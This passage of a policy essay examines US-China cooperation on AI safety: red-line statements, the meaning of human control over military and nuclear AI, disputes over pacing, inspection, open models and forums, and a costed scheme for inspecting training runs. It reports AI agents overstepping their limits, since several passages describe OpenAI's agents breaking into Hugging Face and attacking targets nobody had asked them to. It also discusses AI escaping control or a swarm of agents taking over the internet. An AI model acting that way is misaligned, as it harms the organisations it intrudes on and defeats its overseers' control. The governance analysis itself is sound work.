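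The American version is also unsettled. Bessent spoke of any military decision, while *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding as covering major strikes. Udinmwen adds that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### What scientists have signed

Scientists from the two countries have been more specific than their leaders, partly because they bind nobody but themselves:

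| Statement | What it asks for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing consensus statement, March 2024** | No AI may copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, or carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself | More meetings of scientists |
| **Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025** | Governments should agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026 | No such agreement by early December 2026 |
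| **Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025** | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it | No ban in either country |
| **Meeting at the US Capitol, April 2026** | More cooperation between governments; no signed text | The Trump–Xi summit in Beijing two weeks later, with no known connection |

The superintelligence appeal is the best example of an overlapping consensus among individuals. Andrew Yao signed it, as did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. It is hard to think of a political theory that all three share. In China Daily, Zeng Yi refers to the official "community with a shared future for humanity" to explain why safety has to come before superintelligence. He argues that one country might build the first superintelligence alone, but that making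 it safe for everyone will take worldwide cooperation. An American pastor could support the same ban out of a belief that only God should create minds.

At the Capitol, Senator Bernie Sanders questioned Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and, by video, Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026) gives Xue's answers. He said that international efforts had been "fragmented" because people cannot see the risks clearly, technology changes faster than rules do, and the major AI countries are rivals. None of these reasons is a difference of values. He told Sanders that if one country is not safe, "all of us are not safe", and suggested working together on safety standards and emergency protocols.

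Xue may have avoided mentioning values out of politeness, since a senator was present, but the record of joint statements supports him. Chinese and Western scientists have repeatedly agreed on what AI must not do. Their governments have not taken up these prohibitions, and the usual explanation is competition. Neither government has said that the prohibitions conflict with its country's traditions.

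Scientists, however, give up little by signing a call for red lines, while a government that accepts one may have to close a profitable laboratory. Agreement among scientists therefore shows that the traditions allow common limits, but it is much weaker evidence that states will accept the losses those limits impose.

### When a shared word meets a hard case

A skeptic could object that agreements like these are only verbal, because two governments can sign a sentence about "control" or "safety" and later discover that they meant different things. The leaders' sentence on nuclear weapons mentioned only the decision to use them, but it has already been restated more broadly. Sun describes it as a promise to keep nuclear weapons always under human control, and MIRI as a promise not to give AI control of them. If an AI chose the targets and a human only approved or rejected the strike, that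 would satisfy the leaders' wording, but probably not Sun's.

"Involved" is weaker still. Suppose an air-defense system picks out 100 approaching aircraft and a soldier spends two seconds approving each shot. The soldier is involved in every decision but may not have understood any of them.

"Safety" is also difficult to translate. EconoTimes reported that Xi called for coordination against AI "security risks", while Xinhua used "safety risks". Both terms presumably translate *anquan*. If American and Chinese officials tested a model together, they would agree that it must not explain how to make nerve gas, but not on whether it may accurately describe the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. A Chinese regulator could count that description as an *anquan* failure.

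The White House reported in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A channel for "SI incidents" could cover any chatbot fault if the term means AI in general, as Trump uses it, but no existing system if it has the meaning researchers give it. In November, Xinhua still reported Xi as using the term "artificial intelligence".

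Such gaps can do damage years later. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses banned the development of space-based systems, but in 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new reading that exempted new technologies such as lasers. The Soviet government rejected this reading. Both sides had accepted the same text for thirteen years, until the United States wanted to build something the negotiators had barely discussed. AI will produce many more developments that negotiators did not foresee.

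The obvious reply is to define the terms beforehand. Experts have begun to do so. Since 2019, Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security, and Xiao and colleagues mention three reports on AI terminology that came out of them. For nuclear weapons, Sun suggests dividing the path to a launch into steps and identifying the risks at each one. Applied to the 2024 sentence, his method might produce rules like these:

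1. A named person must give every launch order, and silence never counts as an order.
2. That person must see at least one warning that does not come from an AI system.
3. No AI system may hold the codes that release a weapon.

None of the rules mentions dignity, harmony or the Party. They turn an abstract principle into agreement on particulars, which is what Sunstein recommends. They would also exclude the system that launches unless someone cancels it, so the strategist and the liberal would have to argue about that case before signing rather than during a crisis.

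Precise definitions have drawbacks. Some texts exist only because they are vague, and the Bletchley Declaration might have had far fewer signatories if it had defined "catastrophic". A government can also evade a precise list by claiming that anything missing from it is allowed. Definitions also become outdated. The scientists who met in Beijing drew a line at autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but gave no figure. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two years later, a signatory would have had to decide how much damage is serious before saying whether the agents had crossed the line.

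Brian Wong proposes that officials and experts from both countries form a committee to keep a shared list of danger signs up to date, including AI that seeks power or acts against humans. This would suit AI better than a fixed text, though either government could delay changes it disliked. A good first step would be for the two governments to define an "incident" as any case in which an AI system enters another organization's computers without permission and without its operator intending it to. That definition would cover both the Hugging Face break-in and any similar accident in Shanghai. Each government would still have to admit that an accident had happened, and there would need to be some way to verify that it had done so.

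## Disputes over pace, inspection, open models and forum

Even if China and Western countries agreed on what counts as an incident, they would still disagree about how fast AI should advance, who may inspect a developer, whether powerful models should be free to download, and where governments should settle such questions. On each issue, Chinese officials hold roughly the view one would expect from a country that is catching up, though their view might also come from Chinese tradition. One way to tell is to look at what other countries did when they were behind and what China did when its own position changed.

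### Speed limits and ceilings

Dario Amodei thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

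Amodei proposes three steps: each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

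Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as hoping that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The commerce ministry spoke of "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), which also reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

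The serious argument behind these complaints is that a slowdown freezes the leader's advantage. Whether it does depends on the kind of rule. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some scale of capability and gains 4 points a month, while the follower scores 88 and gains 6:

| Rule | Leader after six months | Follower after six months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 124 | 124 | 0 |
| **Both may gain 2 points a month** | 112 | 100 | 12 |
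| **The same limit, and chip controls hold the follower to 1 point** | 112 | 94 | 18 |
| **Any speed, but a ceiling of 110** | 110 | 110 | 0 |

Amodei combines a limit on the pace of AI development with chip controls, which is the worst of these rules for the country that is behind. A ban on superintelligence, like the one Andrew Yao signed a call for, would cap how far anyone can go and so let that country catch up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* notes that Pause AI, an activist group, also wants a treaty that China would sign. Beijing's argument therefore counts against Amodei's version of a slowdown much more than against slowing down in general.

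Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, calls it contradictory to ask China for cooperation while holding it back. The two are not strictly contradictory, since in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty while Western countries still refused to sell the Soviets advanced computers. But the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles by then, so the treaty fixed a rough equality, whereas China would be agreeing to stay behind in AI.

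Amodei's reason for chip controls is that a leader that slows down alone may be overtaken. Trump raised the same risk as an objection to any slowdown, calling such efforts part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. He fears that America would lose its lead if it slowed down, while Beijing fears that a slowdown combined with chip controls would preserve that lead. Both can be right because they have different slowdowns in mind.

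Other Western critics question Anthropic's role or the case for an American lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide everything else. This question is harder for Amodei, because a lead wouldn't protect anyone if nobody controlled the technology.

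On September 13, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, China's Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, published his own in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, Chen calls AI a new arena for rivalry among major powers, and treats innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. The essay is not binding, but Chen heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, which can act on it.

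Chen mostly fears what hostile foreigners could do with AI. According to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), his essay doesn't mention human extinction and puts first the damage that deepfakes and "cognitive warfare" could do to social stability. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he also worries about weaknesses in critical systems. He named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's infrastructure. Chen agrees with Amodei that frontier models are dangerous, but as an intelligence chief who sees the danger in foreign hands, he will want stronger defenses at home. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) leads with his call for a comprehensive system of prevention and control.

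Within days, TC260 published version 3.0 of its framework, with its warning about self-improving AI. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people assume. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes both Wagner and Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia. Su says China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability". The two remarks are compatible, since a government can agree that a risk exists and still reject a proposed response to it.

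Nuclear testing is a close precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing bombs above ground. China, which had not yet tested one, denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected a monopoly. France, which had a young arsenal but no Confucian tradition, also refused to sign. Both countries tested bombs for the next three decades and signed a complete ban in 1996, after their final tests.

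This is strong evidence that position matters more than tradition in disputes about pace. If so, China would become readier to slow down once it had drawn level, and the United States would start to call pacing a trap if it fell behind. Washington could test Beijing sooner by proposing a ceiling and promising to relax chip controls in stages as China kept to it. If Beijing refused even that, its complaint that pacing would freeze the American lead would look like a pretext. Supporters of democratic leadership would oppose the offer, though, because they want to keep the lead.

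### Who may look inside a developer

Chinese officials treat sovereignty as the first principle, so foreign inspectors may enter only with China's consent and on equal terms. They do accept some scrutiny from outside the developer. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that China hasn't proposed embedding evaluators in companies, though its standards let developers commission outside assessments and anticipate that independent researchers will test open models. But an assessment would not reassure Washington if the assessor were Chinese and reported to a Chinese regulator.

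American evaluators have the same problem in reverse. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. They can tell the American public whether Anthropic keeps its promises, but Beijing would have to trust their reports.

Scher and colleagues, who fear that AI could cause human extinction, make verification central to their proposed treaty because the parties don't trust each other. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that technical checks would let both countries slow automated AI research without naive trust. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for this kind of coordination. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Trump took the opposite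 view in September, saying that a leader doesn't open up to its rival. Some Chinese scientists disagree with their government's reticence. In Venice in 2024, Andrew Yao and other Chinese and Western scientists called for independent research on verification.

The history of arms control shows no fixed principle on either side:

| | **Accepted** | **Resisted** |
|---|---|---|
| **China** | Nuclear inspectors at declared civilian sites, and chemical weapons inspectors | Any inspection of its nuclear weapons; easy approval of test-ban inspections, which need 30 of 51 votes at its insistence |
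| **United States** | Soviet and then Russian inspectors living beside a rocket plant in Utah from 1988 to 2001 | Inspections under the biological weapons treaty, which it rejected in 2001 partly to protect commercial secrets |

Both countries let inspectors see things they have given up or don't mind showing. The Utah plant, for example, had made motors for missiles that the United States had promised to destroy. Neither government wants to give up advanced AI, so missile treaties may be a misleadingly hopeful precedent.

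A country with few nuclear missiles hides them so that a stronger enemy can't destroy them all in one strike, and China has long argued that the states with the largest arsenals should disclose and disarm first. In AI, by contrast, the leader has more secrets worth stealing, so one would expect the United States to be at least as nervous about inspectors as China. Trump's remark fits that. As the gap between the two countries narrows, the American fear should fade, because Chinese inspectors would have less to learn.

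Better instruments could settle part of the dispute over inspection. If a device could confirm the size of a training run without revealing anything else about it, a government that still refused inspection would have to explain what it was protecting.

### Models that nobody can recall

Xi has called for open source, and China's action plan describes AI as an international public good. Chen warns that countries ahead in AI will invoke national security, monopolize standards and build closed ecosystems, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026).

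An American decision gives his warning some force. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration had pressured Anthropic to disable access to two of its models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China. A hospital in Nairobi that relied on one of those models would have lost it, and Kenya would have had no say in the decision. If the models had been open, the hospital could have kept using a downloaded copy, but so could the hackers.

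Open models have already helped defenders. The Straits Times reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. The newspaper also reports experts' warnings that people can modify and redistribute open models with little oversight.

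Chinese officials have reason to share that worry, since TC260's warning in version 2.0 about extremists seeking weapons knowledge applies most to open models. The dispute therefore exists within the Chinese government as well as between China and the West.

The question of open models divides Western countries too. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction mostly oppose publishing the weights of very powerful models. The EU's AI Act exempts open models from some duties unless they pose systemic risks. People who want democracies to lead in AI are torn, because an open American model can win users away from Chinese ones but also gives Chinese laboratories something to copy. The White House supported open American models in its AI plan of July 2025.

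Competitive position explains decisions to release open models better than intellectual tradition does. Sharing is consistent with the line about a world that belongs to all, but the free software movement began in Massachusetts in the 1980s. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, withheld those of GPT-3 in 2020 when it was well ahead, and released open-weight models again in 2025, after Chinese developers had won many users with theirs. The Chinese government's reported interest in export controls on the country's best models fits the same pattern. If competitive position is the cause, Chinese developers will publish less as they approach the frontier, and officials will justify this with safety reasons, which may still be sound.

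Whether a model should be released openly should probably depend on what it can do. Suppose 1,000 people want to release a deadly virus, and one of them could manage it without AI. If an open model with its safeguards removed raised that number to five, its release would enable four more people to do it. A closed model with the same knowledge, and safeguards that stopped nine in ten of the extra cases, would enable 0.4 more on average. The case for open release is stronger for software flaws, because a defender with the same model can find and repair a flaw within days, while a vaccine takes months.

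A test could therefore replace much of the argument. Before publishing a model, its developer would remove the safeguards and measure how much the model helped an untrained person do serious harm. Officials who wanted openness only for competitive reasons would then have to respond to the result. Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the American and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before release. This test would be a good first item for those talks.

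### Where governments should decide

Beijing officially prefers the United Nations as the forum, supplemented by WAICO. The argument is that a runaway AI could harm Bolivia as easily as Belgium, so it is fair that both have a say in preventing it. Western proposals such as a two-member council or an alliance of democracies trade some of that fairness for speed or shared values.

China also negotiates directly with the United States, the country it most needs to persuade. Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements of that dialogue, which are almost identical except for what they call the technology. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hoped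 to set up a channel for reporting risks and to exchange standards for testing large models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). The UN's dialogue has not come as close to measures that would affect AI laboratories.

Talks between two governments are also easy to break off, while a body with 190 members would keep meeting despite a dispute between two of them. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

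The dispute over forums may be unnecessary if talks in one forum can prepare for negotiations in another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted to a disarmament committee in 1967. The superpowers first agreed on terms acceptable to both, and the other countries then secured a promise of disarmament in return for joining. That promise has never been fully kept, which is one reason developing countries may want to join negotiations over AI earlier.

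China's view on this question has changed with its circumstances. In January 1965, when Taipei held China's seat at the United Nations, Zhou Enlai suggested that a rival, revolutionary United Nations might be set up. Beijing took over the seat in 1971 and now presents itself as the organization's defender. The United States did much to found the UN, when it could count on a majority there, and has become less supportive as that majority disappeared. The Confucian and Lockean traditions do not explain either change.

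If a country's strategic position determines which forum it favors, Beijing's enthusiasm for the UN should weaken once it can get the votes it wants in WAICO. Wider membership would make that more likely, and The Straits Times reported in September that Singapore was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI bloc. A more immediate test is whether the two governments would share reports from their incident channel with the UN's scientific panel. Sharing them would require little of the two governments and would show whether either takes other countries' safety seriously.

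### Foreign inspectors at a training run

Suppose the United States and China agree to keep every training run below 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and to let each other's inspectors check their largest data centers. A center with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 290 days to reach the limit. Inspectors could count the chips, seal the electricity meters and return every three months. If a center had run at full power throughout, its owner would have to show whether it had been training a model or serving customers.

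The inspectors would need to know about every large data center, because a developer that spread the work over ten of them could finish in 29 days. The inspectors wouldn't need to see the model.

Inspections could deter cheating without being perfect. In the simplified race used earlier, with the loss from a catastrophe set at 1, a state can expect 0.5 if both keep to the limit and 0.70 if it cheats unnoticed. If inspectors catch it and both go back to racing, it can expect 0.275. A state therefore gains by cheating only if its chance of being caught is below about 47%. This assumes that inspectors find the violation before it gives the cheater a decisive lead. The visits every three months are meant to ensure that they do.

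The agreement passes Zhao's test of Confucian improvement, because both sides gain unless one loses more than 0.225 from secrets exposed by inspections. The ideal of harmony also supports it, because an inspector who points out a fault does for a laboratory what Yan Ying did for his ruler. A Confucian would want the inspectors to help repair the fault too, and might dislike the use of sealed meters because it treats a partner as a suspect.

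Official Chinese doctrine allows inspections that China has consented to, especially if Americans accept the same ones. Chinese officials could still object that two countries are deciding for everyone. People who fear extinction would welcome the inspectors but consider the limit far too high. Defenders of rights would ask who publishes the findings, and whether foreign inspectors may search a private company without a warrant. Supporters of democratic leadership would expect some inspectors to be spies.

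To separate principle from distrust, imagine a sealed device that reports only whether a run has passed the limit, and that cannot leak or lie. Objections that disappear once the device replaces the inspectors came from distrust:

| View | Objection that remains | Objection that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **Confucian improvement** | None, if both gain | One side loses more secrets |
| **Harmony** | A yes-or-no answer doesn't help anyone repair a fault | None |
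| **Official Chinese doctrine** | Other countries have no equal say | Inspectors gather intelligence |
| **Fear of extinction** | The limit is too high | Hidden runs go undetected |
| **Individual rights** | The public can't see the findings | Inspectors search private premises |
| **Democratic leadership** | Equal limits give up the lead | Inspectors steal the model |

None of the remaining objections justifies refusing inspection itself. Two concern who decides and who leads, and they reflect the countries' positions. Letting inspectors publish their reports and recommend repairs could address the objection based on harmony and the one about public findings. The limit is negotiable, although people who expect a superintelligence to kill everyone would concede little.

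No such device exists yet, and until one does, the most awkward problem is counting chips. Chinese data centers may contain smuggled American chips, and inspectors who recorded serial numbers would help Washington find the smugglers. A Chinese developer would then have good reason to hide the machines that inspectors most need to count. Washington could promise not to use the records to enforce its export controls. American prosecutors would strongly object, but without that promise there would probably be no second inspection.
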